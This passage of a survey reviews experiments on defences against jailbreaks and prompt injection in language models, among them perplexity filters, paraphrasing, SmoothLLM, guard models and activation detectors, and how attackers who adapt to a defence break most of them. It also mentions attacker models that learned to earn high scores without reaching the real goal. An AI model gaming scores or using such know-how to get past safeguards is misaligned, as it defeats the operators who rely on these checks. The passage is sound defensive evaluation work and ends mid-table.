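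They also attacked their own defences. To get past the perplexity filter, they changed the search to look for suffixes that were both effective and fluent. Nearly all the resulting suffixes passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and pushing harder for fluency made the suffixes ineffective. Ten-token suffixes worked better, succeeding 52% of the time without a filter and passing the windowed filter 32% of the time. If success and passing the filter were independent, about 17% of attempts would have done both.

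The paraphraser did worse against an attacker with full knowledge of it. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and found an input that made it reproduce all ten tokens of an attack string. They expected this to be much harder if the attacker could not see the paraphraser's weights. A modified attack string generally did no better against retokenisation than the original.

These results surprised the researchers, because attackers had broken most similar defences for image classifiers. They attributed the difference to the difficulty of searching through text, and asked whether someone would develop much better text optimisers. They wrote that such optimisers would make the security of language models resemble that of computer vision.

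### Better results against suffixes

SmoothLLM confirmed that suffixes were fragile. Robey and colleagues changed 10% of the characters in GCG suffixes, and for two of their three types of change, the attack's success rate fell below 1% on Vicuna and Llama 2, even before any vote between copies. The full method also reduced the success rates of two newer suffix attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to near zero. For PAIR, the rewording attack, they reported a larger reduction than earlier defences had achieved, but did not claim that the rate fell to near zero.

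The researchers described the loss of quality on four language benchmarks as modest but not negligible. The defence can require little extra computation, since a single extra query could make the model up to 20 times more robust.

Deleting the suffix avoids most of these drawbacks. Khachaturov and Mullins tried 20 suffixes on each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

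| Model | Without the suffix filter | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2, newer suffix generator | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, newer suffix generator | 18.4% | 3.9% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate below 4% after filtering, but this figure leaves out the result for GPT-3.5. In one failure, the filter deleted most of a suffix but left two ordinary words, which were enough to get an answer from GPT-3.5. Khachaturov and Mullins blamed the model's poor safety training. They also excluded Vicuna, because it complied with more than half of the requests without any suffix.

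The effect on ordinary tasks was small. Scores changed by no more than 1.5% on two tests in which models write answers, and fell by up to 5.1% on multiple-choice tests. The filter deleted the entire prompt in 2.9% of attacks.

### Gibberish and fluent attacks

A perplexity filter detects only odd-looking text, and all the suffixes in these tests look odd. In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) compared 100 GCG attacks on Llama 2 with 100 AutoDAN attacks. AutoDAN repeatedly changes and recombines readable jailbreak prompts and keeps the versions that work best.

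| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (gibberish suffix) | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| AutoDAN (fluent prompt) | 11% | 11% | 1% |

The filter flagged none of the AutoDAN prompts. Paraphrasing stopped nearly all of them, which is more surprising because rewording a story should not change what it says. Lin, He and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed the model's internal representation of these prompts mainly along the directions that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and changed other aspects of the meaning little. A jailbreak can therefore be fluent and still depend on its exact wording, at least on a model that refuses as readily as Llama 2.

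Paraphrasing was much less effective on models that refuse less. *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten attacks on three older models. Paraphrasing reduced AutoDAN's success from 27.5% to zero on Llama 2, but only from 81.7% to 71.4% on Vicuna. The average success rate of all ten attacks on Vicuna fell from 73.4% to 48.3%. The perplexity filter reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 89.5% to zero and had no effect on the other nine attacks.

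Paraphrasing also made Vicuna more likely to answer plain harmful requests. Their success rate rose from 8.0% to 14.3% on AdvBench and from 17.2% to 23.7% on another collection. The rewording may have removed some of the signs Vicuna used to recognise these requests as harmful. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that paraphrasing raised the attack success rate on Mistral-7B, another small open model. This evidence is weaker because the test ran each prompt only once, with some randomness in the answers.

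Filters that judge meaning can close much of this gap. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), fluent attacks succeeded 74% of the time without a defence and 3% of the time with a guard model, a language model trained to detect harmful text. Five of the six other safeguards, including a system prompt that primed the model to refuse, did not change the rate by more than the margin of error. Each figure came from 300 attempts, so the difference between the guard model and the rest is far too large to be chance.

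### Comparing guardrails on equal terms

In the largest of these comparisons, a 2025 survey of guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues put 13 guardrail configurations in front of Llama 3, a newer and more cautious model than Vicuna, and ran nine attacks. The attacks included prompts that users had shared online, requests in Bengali, and conversations that approached a harmful topic over several turns. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

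| Defence | GCG | ActorAttack (several turns) | X-Teaming (several turns) | Average of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 23% | 91% | 23.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 10% | 23% | 96% | 23.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 2% | 89% | 85% | 30.3% |
| Llama Guard, on the prompt | 10% | 22% | 91% | 22.7% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 23% | 91% | 16.3% |
| GuardReasoner, on the prompt | 0% | 14% | 92% | 13.5% |

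GuardReasoner, which reasons through a prompt before judging it, had the lowest average. SmoothLLM had the highest, almost entirely because of ActorAttack. Without that attack, its average would be 23.0%, compared with 23.8% for the undefended model. A jump from 23% to 89% is so large that it may partly reflect how the test applied SmoothLLM to conversations. SmoothLLM did well against GCG but did little against the other attacks, as its design would suggest.

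The perplexity filter did much worse than in 2023, letting through 62% of the GCG suffixes, whereas Jain and colleagues' filter had let through almost none. Both tests set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of plain harmful requests, so a single odd request could make the filter much more lenient. One perplexity filter's success rate is therefore not a reliable guide to another's.

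Small differences in the table mean little. A filter that only blocks prompts can't help an attacker, so the rise in X-Teaming's success rate from 91% to 96% must come from variation between runs.

The averages also depend heavily on Llama 3's own refusals. PromptGuard let through 60% of the attacks, but only 16% succeeded because the model refused most of those that got through. The same filter would have scored far worse in front of Alpaca.

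### Results on newer models

In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026), paraphrasing held the average success rate of nine attacks on Llama 3.1 to 0.67%. With SmoothLLM, the average was 20%, ranging from zero to 60% depending on the attack. Paraphrasing looks far stronger here than it did on Vicuna, where nearly half the attacks still succeeded. The difference is most likely due to the model. Llama 3.1 refuses nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, so a paraphraser only needs to put the request in plain words.

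Li and colleagues tested commercial models in their work on EvoDefense, which replaces suspicious prompts with a summary and guidelines. They prepared attacks on each undefended model, then repeated them with a defence in place. The table shows the average results for three methods that produce readable jailbreaks. Semantic smoothing is similar to SmoothLLM but rewords the copies of the prompt instead of misspelling them.

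| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing | EvoDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-chat | 12.9% | 12.5% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.7% | 22.5% | 19.6% | 8.3% |

Attack success rates varied more between the undefended models than between most of the defences. Claude Haiku 4.5 with no input layer resisted these attacks better than Gemini 3 Flash did with any of the layers tested. An operator who can choose the model may therefore gain more from that choice than from adding an input layer. On GPT-5-chat, SmoothLLM made almost no difference, while rewording cut the success rate by about two thirds.

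EvoDefense's lead is less certain, because its designers ran the test and some of the rival results look wrong. For example, the Self Defense method only checks answers after the model has written them, so it shouldn't make attacks succeed more often. Yet AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 5% to 38% with Self Defense, and it also rose with all five other rival defences. Another defence, Self Defend, appeared to raise one attack's success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 2% to 46%. Errors in the set-up or scoring are a more plausible explanation than defences backfiring so badly.

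These models were no longer the strongest available when the paper came out. Li and colleagues left out newer ones because of the cost, and most other comparisons use small open models for similar reasons.

Newer models can also serve as the filter. Shavit used GPT-5.2 to detect attacks in 400 AutoDAN-style prompts. It caught 60% in a single pass and 98% with a staged procedure of decoding and chunking. It also flagged 2% of 200 harmless prompts, while DeepSeek-V3.2 in the same role flagged none and caught 92.5% of the attacks. A language model wrote the harmless prompts, so the error rate on real users' messages could be quite different. The results still suggest that how a filter processes a prompt can matter as much as which model it uses.

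### Quality, false positives and delay

Transforming every prompt has turned out to reduce the quality of responses more than the 2023 figures suggested. When Pu and colleagues paraphrased ordinary instructions for Llama 2, its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 69.6% to 34.1%. Jain and colleagues had found a loss of only 10% to 15% on other models. The two groups may have used different paraphrasing set-ups, and a poor paraphraser can lose details the user cares about.

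Damaged prompts seem to affect stronger models less. In Li and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM reduced the win rates of four small open models by 36 to 59 percentage points, but those of the three commercial models by only 8 to 11. The commercial models' answers could have worsened more than these figures suggest, because AlpacaEval compared them with those of a much older model, and an answer can get noticeably worse and still win that comparison.

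Harmless prompts that sound dangerous are a harder test than ordinary instructions. XSTest contains many of these, such as questions that use a violent word in an innocent sense. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* gives the following rates for Llama 3.1:

| Defence | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 2.5% |
| SmoothLLM | 10.0% | 8.0% |
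| Paraphrasing | 33.2% | 6.5% |
| Erase-and-check | 46.8% | 0% |

Paraphrasing worked very well against jailbreaks on this model, but it also made the model refuse a third of these harmless prompts. It also let through more of the harmful prompts in the set, as it had on Vicuna. Erase-and-check refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, far more than in Kumar and colleagues' own test, where the safe prompts were easier and resembled the filter's training examples.

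Filters vary just as widely. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found that some, including Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma family, blocked a lot of safe content. Others missed unsafe content, and only a few balanced the two kinds of error reasonably well. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found high refusal rates on XSTest, especially for defences that use fixed rules or ask a model to reflect cautiously on the request.

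Filters wrongly flag fewer harmless prompts when they check the model's answer as well as the prompt, because a harmless answer is good evidence that the prompt was harmless. In tests by Wang, Ji and colleagues, WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of alarming but harmless prompts when it was given only the prompt, and fewer than 5% when it was also given the answer.

However, for the same detector, checking after the model had answered always took longer than checking the prompt alone, partly because a prompt filter can stop an attack before the main model writes anything. Most of the guardrails added no more than half a second. GuardReasoner, the most effective on average, was among the slowest and used the most memory. Paraphrasing took longer still relative to the model's own work. Pu and colleagues found that it roughly doubled the average time to generate each token, whereas the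 perplexity filter added no measurable delay.

### How far to trust the figures

A success rate depends on the judge as well as the defence. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automated judges to GCG attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3 and compared them with human labels. The human labels gave similar success rates for the two models, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. The widely used HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer (4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3), while OpenAI's moderation tool made it look less safe (3.5% and 7.7%). The classifier missed many harmful answers about misinformation, and the moderation tool counted refusals as harmful, mostly when the request was about weapons.

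A judge model can also refuse to score an answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, this happened with 240 of about 8,000 answers, which were long and substantive, not refusals by the model under test. Counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the attack success rate for each defence by 7 to 9 percentage points. A difference of a few points between defences in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better, since the papers often use different judges, prompts and definitions of success.

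Larger differences are more informative. A well-designed fixed test can show that a defence stops particular known attacks on a particular model, and how much worse it makes the model for other users. Stopping known attacks is useful because anyone can copy a published jailbreak.

However, the prompts in a fixed set can't change in response to the defence, and the guardrail comparison hinted at how much this matters. X-Teaming, which plans conversations and revises them in response to the model's replies, succeeded at least 85% of the time against 12 of the 13 configurations. In a separate 2025 test, attackers who adapted to each defence broke most of twelve published defences, including several that had done very well against fixed attacks.

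## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defence

A developer has to choose a defence before anyone attacks it, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that a fair test gives the attacker this advantage. They adapted their attacks to twelve published defences, including layers that process inputs and models trained to resist attacks, and fully or substantially broke all of them.

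### Why tests assume an informed attacker

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in an 1883 work on military ciphers that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Designs are hard to keep secret because researchers publish their defences, companies describe their products, and customers can learn a lot about a filter by sending it prompts and seeing which ones it blocks. If a defence works only because nobody has studied it, one attacker who does so can defeat it for all its users.

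*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) argues that, for prompt injection, only a test against an attacker who knows the defence can support a claim of robustness. Results differ widely between experiments, partly because the attackers have different amounts of knowledge and feedback.

The main precedent comes from image recognition, where one popular defence against tiny, misleading changes to an image was to transform each image before classifying it, for example by compressing it or altering it at random. Such defences did well against standard attacks, which follow the classifier's gradient, but many only hid the gradient and left the classifier vulnerable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke such defences by taking the transformation into account. They substituted a smooth approximation for steps that had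 no usable gradient, and averaged over many random draws when a step was random.

Attacks on image classifiers are an imperfect guide to attacks on language models. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple programs that need little computation attack image classifiers far better than people do, whereas automated attacks on text are slow and skilled people often do better. A text defence can therefore survive automated adaptive tests, as some of Jain and colleagues' defences did, and still fail against a human attacker.

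### Random defences and repeated attempts

An attacker may not need any clever averaging to beat a random defence. Such a defence treats the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that fails once may get through later. If one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the formula for repeated attempts given earlier puts the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds at about 87%. It gives these results for better defences and more persistent attackers:

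| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

If a defence makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps a lot if attempts are expensive or risky, for instance because the operator suspends accounts after several blocked prompts. It helps less against a script that sends prompts automatically, or against an injection on a busy web page, where every visit by an agent is another attempt.

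The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A deterministic filter always returns the same result for the same prompt, so the attacker has to change the prompt to get another chance. If a defence always stops some requests and usually lets others through, applying the formula to the average success rate overstates how much repeated attempts help.

An attacker's success over several turns can also come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an attacker model that had ten turns to get a request past both a monitor and the model behind it, and could see how its earlier turns had failed. In tests on 100 requests, with 20 runs of each, it did no better than it would have by repeating its first turn ten times independently. Using an automated search to improve the attacker's instructions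 did raise its single-turn success rate, from 20% to 26%.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack, each of which repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results, and keeps and revises the best attempts. The first follows gradients, like GCG, and they used it against only one defence because they consider such methods unreliable on text. The second uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker model on the scores its prompts receive. The third is a search in which a language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the defended system for each scenario. The fourth relied on more than 500 people who entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

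Earlier sections described several of the twelve defences. Among the others, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a safety text that its designers optimised against known attacks. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the word. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If any tool calls appear in both runs, they probably came from an injection.

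| Type | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and marking | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt sandwiching | about 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | succeeded in every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case tested |
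| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Both defences had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. The attacks built into AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test, so, as they acknowledge, the rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences. An attack on circuit breakers succeeded if the model answered a harmful request, while an attack on StruQ succeeded if the model produced a chosen phrase, which is a much less serious failure. The researchers also had to check every success by hand, because the attacker models sometimes learned to earn high scores without achieving the real goal.

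The table shows that preprocessing and training both failed. Many of the successful injections read like routine workplace notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of genuine text. The trained models had learned from attacks that their developers prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training for image classifiers, which also failed to generalise. For image classifiers, only training that kept searching for new attacks gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack it searched for. OpenAI's later training with GPT‑Red keeps searching for new attacks, so the failure of these three trained defences is weaker evidence about how well that training works.

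The new attack used only text, unlike Schwinn's earlier attack on circuit breakers, which altered embeddings. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) gives an example in which an adaptive attack defeated Data Sentinel 100% of the time, adding to the evidence against that defence.

The twelve defences did not include paraphrasing, retokenisation or random changes to the prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence about those transformations. Nasr and colleagues also left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. An injection can't change such a plan, so the attacks would have failed in most of the scenarios, but the design suits only some tasks.

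People were the most successful attackers. At least one contest participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the automated search covered, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison is between hundreds of people and a single run of the search. Of the three individuals who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

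Most individual submissions still failed. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. However, if 500 independent submissions each had a 0.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 87% of the time.

### Extra training and input layers on the same model

The AgentDojo results allow one fairly direct comparison, because Meta-SecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B. Nasr and colleagues used the same search and 80 attack scenarios to test the original model, both alone and behind seven defences, and the fine-tuned model alone.

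| Set-up | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 alone | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| + Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 39% |
| + prompt sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 | 54% |
| + PromptGuard | 35% | 99% | 22 | 58% |
| + MELON | 23% | 95% | 13 | 58% |
| + Protect AI | 31% | 94% | 22 | 29% |
| + Model Armor | 33% | 82% | 22 | 51% |
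| + PIGuard | 1% | 61% | 45 | 31% |
| Meta-SecAlign alone | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the fixed attack without making the model less useful. It mainly delayed the adaptive search, raising the median number of queries for a successful attack from 14 to 37. PIGuard delayed the search slightly more and stopped more attacks entirely, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Most of the other layers neither delayed the search much nor stopped many attacks. Differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance, because results varied a lot between runs of the search. The medians also exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded.

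The choice of model mattered more than most of the layers. The search succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios with no layer added, and in 47% to 81% with one. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in more than 75% of scenarios with every layer except PIGuard, where it succeeded in 71%. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a layer, so the model would have had a perfect score in a test that used only that attack.

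### What real attackers know and can afford

One objection to these results is that real attackers rarely have so much information. When Nasr and colleagues tested filters, the search used both the filter's verdict and its confidence score, which a commercial service has no reason to reveal. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. By contrast, someone who hides an instruction in an email to a stranger may never find out what the stranger's assistant did with it.

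However, attackers did not need to know about the defence to beat it. The search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% once the attacker knew how it worked. Contestants also got through, even though the organisers hadn't told them that a defence might be present. Feedback seems to matter more than documentation, and an attacker can get feedback by practising on another copy of the system. In a later experiment on web agents, described below, such practice carried over well.

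A more serious objection concerns how much computation the attacks need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set this aside, because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if it can be broken with a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors. Such a defence may still be useful to an operator, because many attackers are opportunists who copy a published prompt and give up when it fails. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters have practical value against these attackers.

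Limiting the number of attempts does little to protect a model that attackers can break quickly. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), where the strongest attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted only 3% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, and 1% at the full budget. The cost of finding a successful prompt also deters attackers less when they can reuse it many times.

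Combining several checks should make attacks harder still, because the attacker needs a single text that passes all of them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends this after reviewing the adaptive tests, including one by Zhan and colleagues in which all eight defences against injection failed more than half the time. It suggests that the checks rely on different kinds of evidence, such as where a text came from or whether two models disagree about it. Adding more filters of the same kind may not be enough, because Nasr and colleagues combined several guardrails and still got through.

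Persistent attackers gain much less against a defence that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended configurations against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets, in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was an output filter, written in ordinary program code, that checked each answer before the user saw it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Its task was easier than most because the operator knew exactly which secrets to look for, whereas no short program can recognise every harmful answer.

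### How strong was PromptArmor's test?

PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions, is the most promising counterexample among input transformations. Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo's 629 combinations of user task and attack goal. Without a defence, at least one of four fixed attacks achieved its goal in 54.53% of cases. When PromptArmor used GPT-4.1, no attack succeeded. The agent also completed 72% of its users' tasks while under attack, up from 64% without the defence. PromptArmor flagged only 0.56% of clean texts.

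These results depend on a capable model. With GPT-3.5 as the cleaner, 6.84% of attacks succeeded, and the model wrongly flagged 11.24% of clean texts. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrongly flagged 63% of clean texts when it answered directly, and missed 76% of injections when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind.

To test adaptive attacks, Shi and colleagues used AgentVigil, a fuzzing program that generates attack templates and keeps refining those that succeed most often. They ran it once against undefended agents and once against agents with PromptArmor, and kept the five best templates from each run.

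| Attack | Success with no defence | Success with PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Four fixed attacks | 54.53% | 0.00% |
| Templates refined against undefended agents | 70.48% | 0.00% |
| Templates refined against PromptArmor | 36.99% | 0.34% |

The 0.34% is impressive, but the attack seems to have been fairly weak, since even with no defence, the templates refined against PromptArmor worked only about half as often as the others. The program may have had to make them less forceful to avoid detection, or it may have learned little because nearly everything it tried failed.

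Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, explain why a strong defence can stall an attacker that learns from its successes. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for this task, the attacker model writes a group of injections, and each one scores $r_i=1$ if it works and 0 if it fails. The model then learns from the difference between each score and the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon},$$

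where $\sigma_r$ measures the spread of the scores and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every injection fails, all the scores equal the average and every $A_i$ is zero, so the attacker learns nothing. If one happens to work, the attacker may start writing near-copies of it and stop exploring. Against a small version of Meta-SecAlign, the standard method's success stayed close to zero, while a version that kept exploring and gave more weight to rare successes improved steadily. Someone who had run only the standard method could easily have concluded that the defence was robust.

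Yin and colleagues then tested eight defences on 13 sets of tasks and found none that both resisted adaptive attacks and kept the model highly useful. Their attacker saw only the defended model's outputs and had trained on just 100 examples from one of the 13 sets.

The AgentVigil test of PromptArmor was also narrower than Nasr and colleagues' tests. It applied the same five general templates to every scenario, whereas their search wrote new text for each one. Shi and colleagues left out white-box attacks, arguing that most agents run on models whose weights are secret, and they didn't use human attackers. The test is therefore good evidence that PromptArmor withstands this fuzzer, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a determined person. Nasr and colleagues' results don't show that PromptArmor would fail, because they didn't test it and the filters they broke were mostly small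 classifiers, which are much worse at interpreting text than GPT-4.1.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may use. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. An attacker who knows the defence could still use the standard attack, so the adaptive one can't have been the best available. The paper acknowledges that its low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

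*CausalArmor* (2026) reports tests of PIGuard on Gemini 3 Pro against an attacker who could read the conversation and tailor injections to it. PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 88.87% to 5.57%, although the agent's success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 74% to 55%. This seems to conflict with the 71% attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues reached against PIGuard, but their attack adapted in a different way, by searching for wording that PIGuard fails to flag.

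*MINE* (2026) describes another transformation that deletes suspicious passages. Its designers wrote an attack to get past it, which plants two passages on the document's own topic at opposite ends of the document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on short documents and 23.20% on long ones. These figures come from one hand-designed attack, so a search that could revise the attack's wording might succeed more often.

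Weaker attacks probably explain much of the variation between studies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed and best adaptive attack on each of several defences for a small Qwen model. The average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, which is far below the rates in Nasr and colleagues' tests. Adaptive attacks still succeeded up to half the time against some of the defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign.

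### Detectors that read the model's internal state

Some filters examine the main model's activations as it processes a prompt, rather than the text. In principle, this lets them use any information the model has extracted from the prompt. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four detectors of this kind and one of their own, MTK, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They extended GCG to search for suffixes that would jailbreak the model while the detector classified them as harmless. The attacker had full access to the model and the detector.

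| Detector | Attacks detected on Llama 2 | Attacks detected on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% |

On average, 60% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 88% of those on Vicuna evaded the first four detectors and got a harmful answer. These detectors rely on one or a few fixed features of the model's internal state, so an attacker who knows which ones can optimise against them. MTK instead measures how a prompt's similarity to known harmless prompts changes from layer to layer.

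MTK's better result calls for some caution because MTK's designers also devised the attack on it. MTK ranks prompts by similarity, and a ranking has no gradient for an attack to follow, so their attack had to approximate one. Defences for image classifiers without a usable gradient also looked strong until someone found a better approximation.

The defence JBShield followed a similar course. Its designers had reported that suffix attacks never succeeded in some settings, even when the attack took account of the defence. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, designed a better attack on the same model, Llama 3 8B, which had an average success rate of 46.2% and a maximum of 53.4%. They then built a replacement defence that checks several layers at once, and attacked it with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.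 The replacement therefore makes attacks harder, at least until an independent group tests it. The original evaluation of JBShield had also used the term "adaptive", so the label alone doesn't show how hard evaluators tried to break a defence.

### Recent models and web agents

Newer models can look very secure against fixed injections, even without an added input layer. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave seven web-browsing agents 1,024 tasks each. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When an attacker could revise each injection up to 64 times, the rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and 78.81% to 95.41% for the other five.

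Some of that rise could come from having 64 attempts instead of one. For GPT-5.5, the original rate of 0.49% would produce at most about 27% after 64 independent attempts, so revising the injections clearly helped. Sonnet 5 started at 2.05%, and repetition alone could have raised that to as much as 73%, so we can't tell from its result whether revising the injections helped. Sonnet 5 was much more vulnerable to attacks that only had to influence its answer, which succeeded on 40.57% of tasks, than to attacks that had to change something in an application, which succeeded on 7.90%.

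Jailbreaks succeed less often on recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that an adaptive search succeeded in between 5.02% and 8.75% of attempts on three Claude models, and did better than fixed templates on all three. On Fable 5.1, however, a single persuasive message with no feedback succeeded 7.63% of the time, almost as often as the search, so adapting to the model's replies gained little there.

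*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of defences for web agents that year, shows why success rates for adaptive attacks should be reported alongside rates for fixed attacks. It tested 21 defended configurations by putting deceptive pop-ups on copies of real websites. Some agents saw only screenshots, and others also received a list of the page's buttons and links. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise a page. Average attack success reached about 92% for both kinds of agent.

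Most of these defences had already failed, though. The original pages succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences barely changed that. Adaptation made a clear difference only where a defence had been working:

| Defence | Type of agent | Original pages | Adapted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshots and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
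| In-context examples | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |

SnapGuard had caught the original pages mainly because they looked unusually plain, and an attacker can easily change how a page looks. DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's task. It was hard to fool in some cases, but it raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs with one type of agent.

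The adapted pages also worked on agents that the attacker had never queried. The researchers optimised the pages against one small model, then tested them on two others behind the same defences. The average success rate ranged from 84% to 95%. An attacker can therefore develop pages using a copy of the defence and a freely available model, without testing them on the real target.

The defender can adapt as well. When the researchers retrained one detector on their attack pages, the success rate of the original pages fell from about 90% to zero. But the detector also flagged many more harmless pop-ups. Its false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that saw only screenshots, and to 76.7% for the other agents. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to the retrained detector.

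## Experiments that combine input layers with safety training

An operator can put an input layer in front of a model that already refuses harmful requests, so it often matters how much protection the two give together. Suppose 10% of attacks get past the model's training and 5% get past a filter. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attacks get past both (0.10 × 0.05). If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the model's training, 5% get past both, and the training adds no protection beyond the filter's.

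Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If the failure rates are *a* and *b*, and the correlation between failures is $\rho$, the share of attacks that beat both is

$$ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

In this example, a correlation of 0.1 between the filter's misses and the model's raises the share of attacks that get past both from 0.5% to about 1.2%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 2.5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of other techniques, even if it fails more often. For example, a filter that misses 20% of attacks independently of the model would let 2% past both. The filter that misses only 5% would let all 5% through if the model failed on the same attacks.

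Luo and Han measured how much several filters reduced attack success on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, both separately and together. Their figures can be compared with what independence would predict:

| Filters | Reduction from each | Combined, if independent | Combined, as measured |
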